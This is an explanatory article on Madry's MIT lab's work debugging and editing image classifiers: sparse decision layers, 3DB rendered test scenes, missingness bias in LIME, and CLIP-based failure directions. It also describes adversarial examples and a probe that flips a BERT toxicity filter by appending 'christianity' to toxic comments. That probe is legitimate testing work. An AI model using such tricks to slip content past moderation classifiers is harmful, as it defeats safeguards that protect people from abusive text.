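# Debugging and editing image classifiers: the work of Aleksander Madry's MIT lab

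## What is model debugging, and why did Madry's lab take it up?

Model debugging means finding the patterns behind a trained model's errors so that someone can act on them. The word "debugging" comes from software, where a programmer traces a crash to a faulty line of code. A machine-learning model has no such line to find, because its rules come from a training procedure that tunes a very large set of numbers on examples. Between May 2021 and June 2022, computer scientist Aleksander Madry's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released five papers on how to find and change a model's faulty rules. Most of the experiments concern image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes.

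A common example of a bad rule involves cows. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the labels a commercial image-tagging service gave to three photographs of cows. For cows on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but not cow. For a third picture, also by the water, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". The likely explanation is that most cows in the service's training photographs stood on grass, so it learned to treat grass as evidence of a cow.

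Three pictures don't prove much, but the same researchers also ran an experiment with camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. They trained a classifier on animal photographs from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on photographs from other days at those sites and from nine new sites. It got 19% of the photographs wrong at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones, though the mix of species was similar. Cropping each photograph to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%. The rate was still more than twice as high at the new sites, so the background is probably not the only cause. Lighting and camera angle also vary from site to site, and the cropped photographs still include some background.

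A high test score can hide all of this. Developers usually test a classifier on photographs held back from the collection they trained it on, so if most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, most cows in the test photographs do too. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of cows, 950 of them on grass. A classifier that gets every cow on grass right and every other cow wrong will score 95% on cows, and the score won't show that it fails on cows on beaches. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2021) argued more generally, in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, that a single test-set score is not enough to reveal the patterns in a model's failures.

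The link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation, which is a link between a class and something that merely tends to appear with it. Grass does predict cows within the collection, but the classifier can make mistakes when someone uses it in a place where grass doesn't predict cows.

### The parts of an image classifier

It helps to think of a classifier as two machines in a row. The first, the feature extractor, turns a photograph x into a list of numbers g₁(x), g₂(x) and so on, the deep features. One of them might be high when the picture has fur in it, another when it has grass, although many deep features match nothing that a person could name. The second machine is the decision layer, which gives each class c a score by adding up weighted deep features:

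score of class c = w₁g₁(x) + w₂g₂(x) + … + b

Each class has its own weights w and constant b, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. If the weight that connects a grass feature to "cow" is large, a lawn alone can raise the score for "cow". Reading the weights to find such links is possible in principle but impractical. ResNet-50, a common network of the period, has 2,048 deep features, so with 1,000 classes its decision layer alone has more than two million weights.

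The figure of 1,000 classes comes from ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs on which most of the classifiers discussed here were trained. Training starts from arbitrary weights and changes them little by little to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Beery and colleagues made their camera-trap classifier by fine-tuning an ImageNet model. Fine-tuning is also the usual way to repair a classifier. For example, a model that fails to recognise cows on beaches can be trained further on photographs of them, if enough can be found.

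Convolutional networks, such as the ResNet and VGG families, extract features by sliding small filters over the image, so they need a complete rectangle of pixels. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and process them as a set of tokens, some of which can be left out. This difference matters a good deal to anyone studying what happens when part of an image is missing. A third kind of model, CLIP, is useful for studying other models. It converts both images and captions into vectors (lists of numbers) in one shared space, where a photograph of a white cat on grass should be close to the caption "a photo of a white cat on grass". Researchers can therefore compare a set of misclassified photographs with sentences.

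### From adversarial examples to backgrounds

Madry's lab was known for something that sounds rather different, training networks to resist adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Many people had proposed defences, usually against one particular attack. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead wrote down what a resistant network would have to achieve against every alteration of a given kind:

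minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label, L the loss, and E the average over the data. S is the set of alterations δ the attacker may make, such as all those that change no pixel by more than a small amount. The inner part of the formula is the attack, a search for the alteration that raises the loss most. Madry's lab ran this search by repeatedly changing the pixels a little in the direction that increases the loss, returning to the edge of S whenever a step left it. The outer part is the defence, which is ordinary training on the altered images. The lab's best network for handwritten digits was more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks the lab tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 46%.

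That left the question of why such tiny alterations work at all, and the lab's answer leads fairly directly to debugging. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that classifiers pick up real patterns in the data that people cannot see. In a two-class task with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they called a feature f useful if it correlates with the label on average, that is, if E[y·f(x)] > 0. The feature is robust if this remains true even when an attacker alters the input to weaken the correlation as much as the permitted alterations allow. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

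In their main experiment, they altered each training photograph imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, then labeled it with that class. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labeled "cat". To a person, the labels in the resulting training set look wrong. Yet a new network trained only on this set classified ordinary, unaltered photographs with good accuracy, so the alterations must carry information that helps to tell cats from dogs. The authors noted in a footnote that the result doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) studies the rest under the name "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. Debugging needs only the weaker claim that a classifier will use whatever predicts the label, whether or not a person would accept it as a reason.

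Image backgrounds are a visible example of the same thing. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, then separated the objects from their backgrounds and recombined them. Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the object blacked out or covered up, still classified around 40 to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Five networks with ordinary ImageNet training scored between 91% and 97% on the original photographs, but only between 56% and 78% when each object was pasted onto a background from a randomly chosen class.

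Some of that fall comes from the cutting and pasting itself, so the fairer baseline is objects pasted onto backgrounds from other images of the same class. Against that baseline, random backgrounds lowered the five networks' accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's.

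They also tried to fix the problem by training on the scrambled pictures, where the background carries no information about the class. This raised accuracy on randomly paired backgrounds by 17 points but lowered it on the original photographs, so the repaired network looks worse to anyone who judges it by the usual test score. Networks with better ImageNet scores tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed, so progress on the benchmark had not simply come from relying more on backgrounds. Researchers still use this kind of picture. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, white or noise backgrounds to isolate what the object contributes.

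### Five papers on debugging

Madry had made the link between explanation and repair some years earlier. In slides for a talk in 2018, Madry noted that an interpretable model's failures are easier to diagnose and to counteract, and that work on robustness could help with interpretability in turn. The five papers came out in this order:

- May 2021, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) 2021: Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, asked whether a decision layer with most of its weights at zero would let people see what a network relies on, without much loss of accuracy.
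- June 2021, at the NeurIPS conference in 2022: Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, asked whether a single tool that renders three-dimensional scenes could find a vision model's failures systematically and automatically.
- December 2021, at NeurIPS 2021: Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, asked whether one can change a classifier's behaviour by rewriting its weights directly, with almost no new data.
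- April 2022, at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) 2022: Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, asked what blacking out part of an image, a step in many debugging methods, does to the conclusions that people draw.
- June 2022, at ICLR 2023: Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, asked how to extract meaningful patterns of error from large datasets without having people look through them.

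This work can be called a program because the papers share authors and aims. Madry is an author on all five, Shibani Santurkar on three, and Saachi Jain, Hadi Salman and Eric Wong on two each. On MIT CSAIL's page for Logan Engstrom, who co-wrote 3DB, the project that Madry leads has a much broader name, "Reliable and Robust Machine Learning". People outside the lab also contributed. Five of 3DB's twelve authors were at Microsoft Research, and three of those five also worked on the missingness paper. David Bau and Antonio Torralba, who were also at MIT, worked on the editing paper. They had earlier developed a way to match individual neurons in vision networks with concepts that people can name.

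The US National Science Foundation, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work, and all three appear in the acknowledgements of at least four of the papers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with an interest in AI safety, appears in three, one of which credits it for a fellowship. Saachi Jain has since become OpenAI's safety chief, Reuters reported in September 2026.

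In its papers, the lab explains that it wanted debugging tools largely because finding failures by hand took so much work. By 2021 researchers had found skin-lesion detectors that relied on irrelevant marks in the image, and comment filters that treated the mention of an identity group as a sign of abuse. But experts had made most of these discoveries one at a time, through long studies of a single model or dataset. Leclerc and colleagues complained that each such analysis needed its own tools and a lot of manual work, and pointed out that the stakes are often too high to release a model and wait for it to fail. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues also objected that existing automatic methods could pick out hard examples, but that these don't necessarily have anything in common that a person could understand and fix.

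The lab also took up debugging because it is a more modest goal than fully describing how a network reaches its decisions. Wong and colleagues set that larger goal aside in favour of tools that "help model designers uncover unexpected model behaviors (semi-)automatically", which they called a more actionable intermediate goal. One advantage is that the results are easy to check. If a tool indicates that a classifier uses grass to recognise cows, one can test the classifier on a photo of a cow on sand. It is much harder to say what would confirm a complete account of a network with millions of weights.

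The lab had uncovered this difficulty itself. If Ilyas and colleagues were right that classifiers also use patterns people can't see, then a tool whose findings are in human terms will leave out some of what the model actually relies on. They concluded in 2019 that explanations both readable and faithful to the model have to start with how the model is trained. Wong and colleagues ran into this problem two years later, when they wanted to show readers what individual deep features respond to. The pictures from standard networks were often hard to make sense of, so they used adversarially trained networks for the main text.

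## Can people see which features a classifier uses, and can they trust what they see?

Wong and colleagues kept ResNet-50's deep features but replaced its decision layer with a more readable one, using a statistical method that sets most of the weights to exactly zero. Someone who wants to know how the network recognises a quill can then examine perhaps 20 features instead of 2,048. This helps only if the sparse layer behaves much like the original and there is a reliable way to find out what each feature responds to.

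### Fitting a sparse decision layer

The method is called the elastic net. In its simplest form it predicts a number y from a list of features x, and chooses the weights β and the constant β₀ that minimise

(1/2N) Σᵢ (xᵢ·β + β₀ − yᵢ)² + λ [ α Σⱼ |βⱼ| + (1 − α) ½ Σⱼ βⱼ² ]

The first term measures the error over N training examples. The second grows with the size of the weights, so the best solution balances a close fit against small weights. The number λ sets how strongly the penalties count, and α sets the mix of the two penalties inside the brackets. To predict classes instead of a number, Wong and colleagues kept the penalties and replaced the squared error with a loss for classification.

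The absolute-value penalty produces the zeros. Cutting a weight from 0.1 to 0 reduces this penalty as much as cutting another from 5.1 to 5, so a feature has to improve the fit by a certain minimum amount to get any weight. With the squared penalty, the first cut reduces the penalty only about a hundredth as much as the second, so this penalty shrinks large weights but seldom removes small ones. It is included because it tends to bring in features together when they carry nearly the same information, whereas the absolute-value penalty alone might keep one of them more or less arbitrarily.

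Nobody knows the right λ beforehand, so the lab fitted the layer at 100 values, from strong to weak, starting each fit from the previous solution. At the strongest value every weight is zero. As λ falls, features gain nonzero weights one after another, and the order gives a rough ranking of how useful they are. The lab chose the sparsest layer in this series, called the regularization path, whose accuracy on held-back training data was within 5% of the best.

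The standard program for this job, glmnet, adjusts one weight at a time and can't use a graphics card, so the lab wrote its own solver, GLM-SAGA, which adjusts all the weights together after processing a small batch of examples. A small batch gives only a noisy estimate of which way the weights should move, so the solver records what each example last contributed and uses that record to cancel much of the noise. It then moves every weight a fixed amount towards zero, setting any that would cross zero to exactly zero. For 50,000 small photographs, glmnet took nearly 13 hours on a six-core processor and GLM-SAGA took 33 minutes on a graphics card. With only 1,000 photographs, glmnet was faster. The whole path for ImageNet took GLM-SAGA about six hours.

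On ImageNet, a layer with about 20 features per class turned out to be nearly as accurate as the original. The lab also measured how well each layer does when it can use only the ten features with the largest weights, and when it can use only the others:

| Features in use (ResNet-50, ImageNet) | Original layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.03% | 72.24% |
| Ten with the largest weights | 58.46% | 69.78% |
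| All except those ten | 55.22% | 10.84% |

So reading the ten largest weights of the original layer would be misleading, because the network gets more than half the photographs right without those features. In the sparse layer, accuracy depends almost entirely on the top ten features. The drop in accuracy from making the layer sparse isn't always this small. On Places-10, a set of scenes in ten classes, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.4%.

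### Tracing an error to one feature

With so few features in play, one can often find the one behind a mistake. Take an invented case, a photograph of a cow on a beach. Suppose the feature extractor returns horns = 2, sand = 3 and long legs = 1, and the sparse layer computes

cow = 1.5 × horns = 3.0

camel = 1.0 × sand + 0.8 × long legs = 3.8

The network's answer is "camel". If we set the sand feature to zero, the camel score drops to 0.8 and the answer becomes "cow".

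Wong and colleagues did the same with real errors. For each feature, they subtracted its contribution to the right class from its contribution to the wrong one, then set the feature with the largest difference to zero. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a sparse layer, zeroing that one feature corrected 26% of the errors, or 5,673 photographs. They then showed crowd workers some of these photographs next to a picture of what the zeroed feature responds to, without naming either class. The workers said the picture matched the photograph 71% of the time, against 17% for a randomly chosen feature. This suggests the network was usually reacting to something people could see too.

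In a separate study, the lab tested whether people could predict the network's behaviour. Workers saw pictures of five features that the network uses for an unnamed class, with their weights, and chose which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. Guessing would give 33.3%. Workers were right 63.0% of the time when they saw features from the sparse layer and 35.6% of the time when they saw features from the original layer. They couldn't just have recognised the class and picked the matching photograph, because those who saw sparse features still did better (57.3% against 30.6%) when the right answer was a photograph of something else.

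Part of the gap comes from the study's design. Five features are a fair sample of the 39 or so that this sparse layer used per class, but a tiny share of the original layer's 2,048. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of the number of features than about whether the sparse layer picks clearer ones, though one could reply that the number of features is exactly why people can't read the original layer.

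The most useful finding came when Wong and colleagues examined two versions of BERT, a language model, that other developers had trained to flag toxic comments. The first was known to treat mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and the second was meant to fix this. After fitting sparse layers, the lab made a word cloud for each feature from the words that raised or lowered it most. In the second model, identity words no longer counted towards toxicity. But the fix had apparently gone too far, because they made up 43% of the words in the clouds for features that counted against toxicity.

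To check this, the lab took toxic comments that the sparse model had flagged correctly and added "christianity" to the end of each. The sparse model then classified 74.4% of them as non-toxic, compared with 62.2% for the original model with its own decision layer. In the paper's three examples, the score fell from 0.51 or 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.49, so a small change in score can be enough to cross the 0.5 threshold and flip the classification. And because the lab chose comments that the sparse model got right, the original model may have missed some of them even without the added word.

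### What the sparse layer leaves unexplained

The check on the original toxicity model matters because the sparse model is a different model. A developer who deploys the sparse version loses some accuracy, but can inspect the weights that actually produce the decision. A developer who keeps the original can use the sparse version to form hypotheses about it, but needs to test each one on the original.

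Sparsity doesn't explain the features themselves, which is a harder problem. The lab pictured them mainly through feature visualization, which starts from a meaningless image and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise one feature's value. For standard networks this tends to produce fine, repetitive patterns, even with extra penalties that favour smoother images, so the lab used an adversarially trained network in the prediction study. The 63% result is therefore evidence about a kind of network that most people weren't using. With its sparse layer, that network was only 57.65% accurate, far below the standard one.

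For the standard ResNet-50, the lab showed workers real photographs instead of synthetic ones. It picked a feature that mattered to two classes, such as marimbas and ice lollies, and displayed the three photographs from each class that activated the feature most strongly. Workers found a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the original. Some of the patterns were spurious correlations that the lab could exploit. Editing water into photographs of other things made the sparse model predict "snorkel", and editing in a chain-link fence made it predict "ballplayer". These edits are better evidence than the workers' descriptions alone, because a plausible description can be wrong.

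Later researchers have kept the sparse layer and tried to make its inputs easier to understand. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes the class from those. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) took the concepts from a trained network's features. They used a second network to separate the features into a larger set of simpler ones, had GPT-4.1 name these and label example photographs, and trained a layer to predict the labels. They then fitted the final layer with GLM-SAGA. On ImageNet, their model was 72.18% accurate when about five concepts accounted for at least 95% of a class's score. The original network was 76.15% accurate, and the best earlier concept model in the comparison was 62.20% accurate.

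Their model allows the same kind of repair as in the example of the invented cow. It mistook one skin lesion for a basal cell carcinoma because it had wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero gave the right diagnosis. But a concept's name may not describe the information the model gets from it. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts in an earlier bird classifier with random words, it still matched an ordinary network while using only one or two "concepts" per prediction, because the labelling method had leaked information about the class into the concepts. Their method reduces this leakage but does not remove it, and they acknowledge that the step from image to concept "remains a black-box".

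Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues used GLM-SAGA in two earlier models but dropped it in *QPM* (2025), objecting that it chooses features step by step and doesn't find the best overall set. When limited to about five features per class on 200 bird species, GLM-SAGA still used 809 different features in total. QPM solves a single optimisation problem that picks, say, 50 features and assigns exactly five to each class, all with equal weight. It then fine-tunes the network so that the features fit their assignments. As a result, the Rottweiler and Doberman classes can differ in only one feature, which responds to the head.

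Even this didn't make each feature mean one thing. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trained QPM on a mixture of birds and cars and found features that responded to both. They split these features by grouping the patterns of network activity that led to them, and the groups separated birds from cars perfectly. Splitting also helped on ImageNet, where the model's lists of possible classes could be 66% as long as before and still contain the right class 88% of the time. Splitting would have gained little if each feature already stood for one concept, so this is fairly good evidence that each feature in a short list can still combine several reasons.

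### What a black patch does to a classifier

Wong and colleagues had a second way to interpret features, a popular method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It normally explains a single prediction, by estimating how much each region of the image contributed to it. In the version that Jain and colleagues tested, it works like this:

1. Divide the image into regions, for example a 14-by-14 grid of patches.
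2. Make 1,000 copies of the image, with a random selection of regions switched off in each.
3. Run every copy through the network and record the score of the class it originally predicted.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this score from which regions were on.
5. Read off the weight of each region. The regions with the largest weights are the explanation.

The second step is the weak point. A convolutional network needs a full rectangle of pixels, so turning a region off means filling it with black or some other colour. LIME then attributes any change in the score to the loss of the region's original content, although the fill colour could also have caused it.

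Jain and colleagues found that covering parts of an image itself strongly affects a classifier's predictions. When they blacked out a random half of each photograph, a ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which makes sense because a photograph covered in black squares looks a bit like a crossword. Even with only a quarter of the image blacked out, the predictions that changed had little to do with the original object. Removing important patches first had much the same effect as removing unimportant ones first. Grey or random colours gave similar results. Blurring did less harm, but a blurred region still contains information, so it isn't really missing.

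They then tested LIME with eight fill colours. For each pair of colours, they compared the lists of most important regions by dividing the number of regions on both lists by the number on at least one. On the ResNet-50, explanations of the same prediction made with different colours agreed barely more than random lists would. A developer who chose blue instead of black could have reached a different conclusion about which regions the network used.

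The second check was an ablation test, which removes the regions an explanation ranks highest and measures how soon the prediction changes. The ResNet-50's own explanations did no better than those from a differently initialised copy, those from a vision transformer, or random ones. But this test also paints regions black, and if any black patch can change the prediction, even a perfect explanation would do no better than chance. The test therefore couldn't show whether the explanations were right or wrong for this network.

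These experiments cast doubt on the regions that LIME highlighted in the 2021 work, but don't refute them. In that work, the lab applied LIME to a deep feature instead of a class score. It took the photograph that raised the feature most and looked for the regions responsible. The later experiments tested only class predictions. But class scores are weighted sums of deep features, so if black patches raise the score for "crossword puzzle", they must be changing some of the features. They needn't change all of them, and a feature for feathers might be unaffected. This objection doesn't apply to the prediction study, which used feature visualization. It probably doesn't apply to the word clouds either, since one can delete a word without painting anything over it.

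### Removing the bias

Jain and colleagues proposed two remedies. The simpler one is to use a vision transformer and delete the tokens of the missing patches. Each remaining token still carries its original position. A small vision transformer kept its original predictions even with large parts of the image missing, and when its prediction changed, the new one was usually related to the old. Its LIME explanations also did better than the alternatives in the ablation test. They were identical across fill colours because deleting tokens involves no fill. Some of the improvement comes from the architecture, since the transformer also did better than the ResNet when the researchers blacked out patches instead of deleting tokens.

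That does not help someone who has to debug a convolutional network. The remedy there is to retrain the network with half the patches of each image blacked out, so that it gets used to black patches. The retrained ResNet-50 changed its predictions much less readily, and its own explanations now did best in the ablation test. But retraining took around 20 hours on four graphics cards, and it produces a new network, which may make its predictions for different reasons than the old one. Sparse layers raise the same problem, but it is worse here because retraining also changes the features.

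A much cheaper correction came from a group that included Eric Wong, an author of both the 2021 and 2022 papers. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, began with a brain-scan classifier that switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when they covered irrelevant parts of the scan, with the tumour still visible. Their method, MCal, leaves the network untouched and adjusts only its list of class scores z:

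corrected scores = Wz + b

They choose the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected answer for a partly covered image matches the network's answer for the full image. The fitting can't get stuck in a false optimum, and it took five seconds or less in their tests with different amounts of data. The bias grows as more of the image is covered, so they fit a separate correction for each fraction covered.

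They measured the bias by comparing the mix of classes that the network predicts with and without missing patches. A score of zero means no shift. On chest X-rays, the uncorrected vision transformer scored 0.170. Retraining lowered this to 0.027, and MCal lowered it to 0.009. On brain scans, retraining had the lowest score, at 0.0007. MCal works well partly because it uses many separate corrections for different fractions of missing patches. A single correction for all fractions usually did worse than retraining.

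Sridhar and colleagues also compared MCal with a method similar to token dropping. Following Jain and colleagues, they used a transformer that blocks all attention to the missing patches. On the X-rays this transformer scored 0.150, hardly better than no correction, which is surprising given the results on ImageNet. One reason may be that in medicine a missing patch can change the right answer. If the only sign of disease is gone, "healthy" is a reasonable prediction, even if the method removes the patch cleanly. Lost evidence can't fully explain the shift towards "healthy", because on the brain scans it persisted when Sridhar and colleagues left the central patches in place, where tumours are most likely to be. But their measure may still count some reasonable changes in prediction as bias, and MCal may be correcting those too.

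They concluded that missingness bias is often a superficial problem in a network's outputs and doesn't require changes inside the network. That seems right for the medical tasks they studied. It is less clear whether it holds for the networks in which Jain and colleagues found the bias, because the image tests used only vision transformers and medical pictures. The size of the correction also grows with the square of the number of classes. W and b contain 20 numbers for the brain scans, which have four classes, but would contain 1,001,000 for ImageNet. Sridhar and colleagues warn that with many classes the correction may fit its training examples without working on new ones.

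## Where does a classifier fail, and can the search be automated?

A sparse layer or a LIME explanation is useful to someone who already has a class or a photograph in mind. To search for the situations in which a classifier fails, the lab tried two other approaches. With 3DB, a developer builds test scenes and watches when the prediction changes. With failure directions, the developer looks for something shared by the mistakes the classifier has already made. Building scenes can show what causes a failure, but only among the changes that someone thought to try. Looking through past mistakes doesn't require guessing what to change, but many things vary at once in ordinary photographs, so it is harder to tell which of them matters.

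### Building test scenes with 3DB

3DB renders scenes with the graphics package Blender and runs a classifier on the pictures. The developer supplies 3D models of objects that the classifier should recognise and environments to put them in. The developer also chooses the "controls", the properties 3DB may vary, such as the object's orientation, its surface texture, the background or the camera's distance. A search policy determines which combinations to render, for example by working through a regular grid. 3DB records the classifier's prediction for each scene and shows the results in a dashboard for comparing accuracy across objects and settings. A picture with a complex background took about 15 seconds to render, so the lab spread the work over many processors.

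Leclerc and colleagues used 3DB to test a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on 3D models from 16 ImageNet classes. Their most detailed example is a coffee mug. 3DB can record which point on the mug's surface each pixel shows, so they could draw a heatmap of the mug, colouring each part by the classifier's accuracy on pictures that show it. The classifier was less accurate when the inside of the mug was visible. They noticed that the mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, and suspected that the classifier relied partly on it.

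To test this, they wrote a new control that fills the mug with a mixture of water, milk and coffee, and rendered it from angles that show the inside. The prediction stayed the same for every mixture at only 20.7% of these viewpoints. The classifier was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and adding water or milk shifted its predictions towards labels such as "bucket" and "pill bottle". Going from the hypothesis to this result took one author less than a day. Because only the liquid changed between pictures, the experiment is good evidence that the liquid affects the prediction. It doesn't prove that the classifier learned this from ImageNet's full mugs. Showing that would require retraining it on mugs with other contents.

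More surprisingly, when the lab rendered the mug in 408 environments, the classifier did best among fields, mountains and open skies, where mugs are rare, and worst indoors and in cities. Accuracy tended to fall as the background contained more edges, so clutter probably mattered more here than whether the setting suited a mug. Some failures appeared only when two controls changed together. For example, the classifier usually recognised an orange at double zoom, but failed at that zoom in one well-lit mountain scene.

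Texture had the largest effect. The lab covered household objects in seven animal skins, such as zebra and crocodile. This reduced accuracy by 90–95% on pictures that the classifier had got right with the original surface, and the new predictions usually matched the skin better than the shape. One exception was a pitcher, which the classifier most often labelled "vase". The lab tentatively suggests that vases in ImageNet have such varied surfaces that the classifier had to learn their shape.

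### Do rendered failures happen in real rooms?

A classifier might fail on a rendered mug only because the rendering looks wrong. To check this, the lab built a digital copy of a real studio room and used 3DB to find ten scenes for each of several objects, five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. The researchers then rebuilt each scene by hand in the real room, using a phone app that laid the rendering over the camera view, and photographed it. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both. This is well above the 50% or so expected if the results were unrelated, given that half the renderings were chosen as failures. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer, whose reflections are hard to reproduce.

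Still, this test covered one classifier in one room that the lab had copied with great care, so it is weaker evidence about the environments the lab downloaded for the other experiments. The 3D models are another weak point. On a plain white background and in an easy pose, the classifier recognised the baseball and the lemon every time, but the mug only 13.4% of the time and the bowl 17.5%. On real ImageNet photographs, it recognised mugs 42% of the time and bowls 84%. The classifier therefore mostly failed to recognise the mug, the lab's main worked example, even in an easy scene. The liquid clearly changed the predictions for this mug, but it might have changed them less for a more typical one.

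Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, made a similar check on models that answer questions about a picture of a car's interior, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. They tested the models on rendered scenes, then rebuilt 53 of the scenes in a real car, with a doll for the baby, and found 89% agreement for a BMW prototype. This figure isn't directly comparable with 3DB's 85%, because they counted each of 12 features separately instead of each picture as a whole. It is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a system that gets 90% of features right in both settings, with unrelated mistakes, would agree 82% of the time by chance.

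Their study is more informative about the search policy. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the scenes that cause the most mistakes and alters or recombines them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, 60% of the scenes found this way led to at least one mistake, compared with 38% of random scenes. When they counted only more serious failures, the figures were 15.2% and 1.5%, so a guided search seems to matter most when failures are rare.

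### Test pictures without 3D models

Every object in 3DB needs a 3D model, which someone has to find or scan. Two years later, the lab replaced the renderer with a diffusion model, which generates pictures from text prompts. However, a prompt can change more than the developer intended. For example, when Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, prompted Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the results. But the plates in these pictures were nearly always empty, whereas plates in ImageNet usually have food on them.

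To solve this, they taught the diffusion model a new "word" for each ImageNet class. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only the vector for the new word, so that prompts containing it produced pictures like the class's training photographs. They then used CLIP to discard pictures that lacked the object or the requested setting. On the generated pictures, accuracy was 90% for ordinary plates and 75% for plates in grass, but only 6% for empty plates. The researchers also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and on grass, which confirmed that emptiness was the problem.

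This lets developers test far more classes, but somewhat less precisely. 3DB can render the same mug from the same angle with and without coffee. A diffusion model makes a new picture each time, so the developer has to compare averages and hope that nothing else has changed. This can go badly wrong, as it did with the plates. The developer also still has to think of a factor such as grass or emptiness before testing for it.

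Other researchers have kept the renderer and added more objects. In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,618 3D models from 560 ImageNet classes. To check that each model was recognisable, they searched for at least one scene in which a standard network classified it correctly. They found one for all but five models, and those five passed once the camera could move closer. This is a weak test, which 3DB's mug would probably have passed too, but it does rule out models that the network fails to recognise in every scene tried.

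They then rendered 5,000 scenes for each 3D model in 100 of the classes and tested 20 networks, from AlexNet to fairly recent transformers. For each network and object, they used regression to estimate how nine factors, such as camera height and light power, affected the gap between the right class's score and the highest score of any other class. Camera distance and elevation were among the three strongest factors for every network. This ranking partly depends on how far the researchers let each factor vary, since any classifier will fail if the object is far enough away. MAPS also can't yet change textures or hide part of an object, so it couldn't have reproduced 3DB's most dramatic result.

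Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked on automating the search in *LychSim*, using a simulator based on a game engine. In one demonstration, a learned policy moves the camera around an object to find the views that Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, handles worst. They show examples of the failures but give no failure rates, so it isn't clear how much the policy improves on random views.

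### Finding what a classifier's errors share

Failure directions need no new scenes. For each class, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues take labelled photographs that the classifier did not train on and mark each one +1 if the classifier got it right and −1 if it got it wrong. CLIP turns each photograph into a vector x. They then fit a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a flat boundary that separates the two groups with as wide a gap as possible. It chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

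½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

where yᵢ is the mark for photograph i. The first term favours a wide gap. The second adds a penalty for each photograph that is on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and C sets how much these penalties count. Any photograph then has a score h(x) = w·x + b. The vector w is the failure direction, and the photographs with the most negative scores are those that most resemble the classifier's mistakes.

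The lab used CLIP because the classifier's own deep features worked poorly. A network that fits its training photographs perfectly may have memorised the unusual ones, so its features for them are a poor guide to similar photographs it hasn't seen. An SVM fitted to those features mostly just reproduced the network's confidence.

An SVM always returns some direction, even if the errors have nothing in common. The lab therefore fits the SVM on part of the data and measures how well it predicts errors on the rest, giving errors and correct answers equal weight. If this cross-validation score is near 50%, the SVM has found no pattern in the errors. When the researchers planted a spurious correlation in the training data, the score rose with the correlation's strength.

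CLIP also makes it possible to describe the direction in words. Let r be the vector for a general caption, such as "a photo of a cat", and c the vector for a more specific one, such as "a photo of a white cat on grass". The score of the specific caption is

h( (c − r) / ‖c − r‖ )

Subtracting r removes what all cat captions share and leaves roughly the whiteness and the grass. Dividing by the length puts all captions on the same scale. The caption with the most negative score becomes the description of the failure.

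The lab first tried this on failures it had created. It trained a classifier to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. It selected the training data so that old men outnumbered old women four to one, and young women outnumbered young men by the same ratio. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the photographs that the SVM flagged as likely errors. In another test, on CIFAR-100, the lab took 20 broad classes with five types of object in each and removed three-quarters of the training photographs of one type in each, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals. The caption for the depleted type came first out of five for 80% of the classes, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

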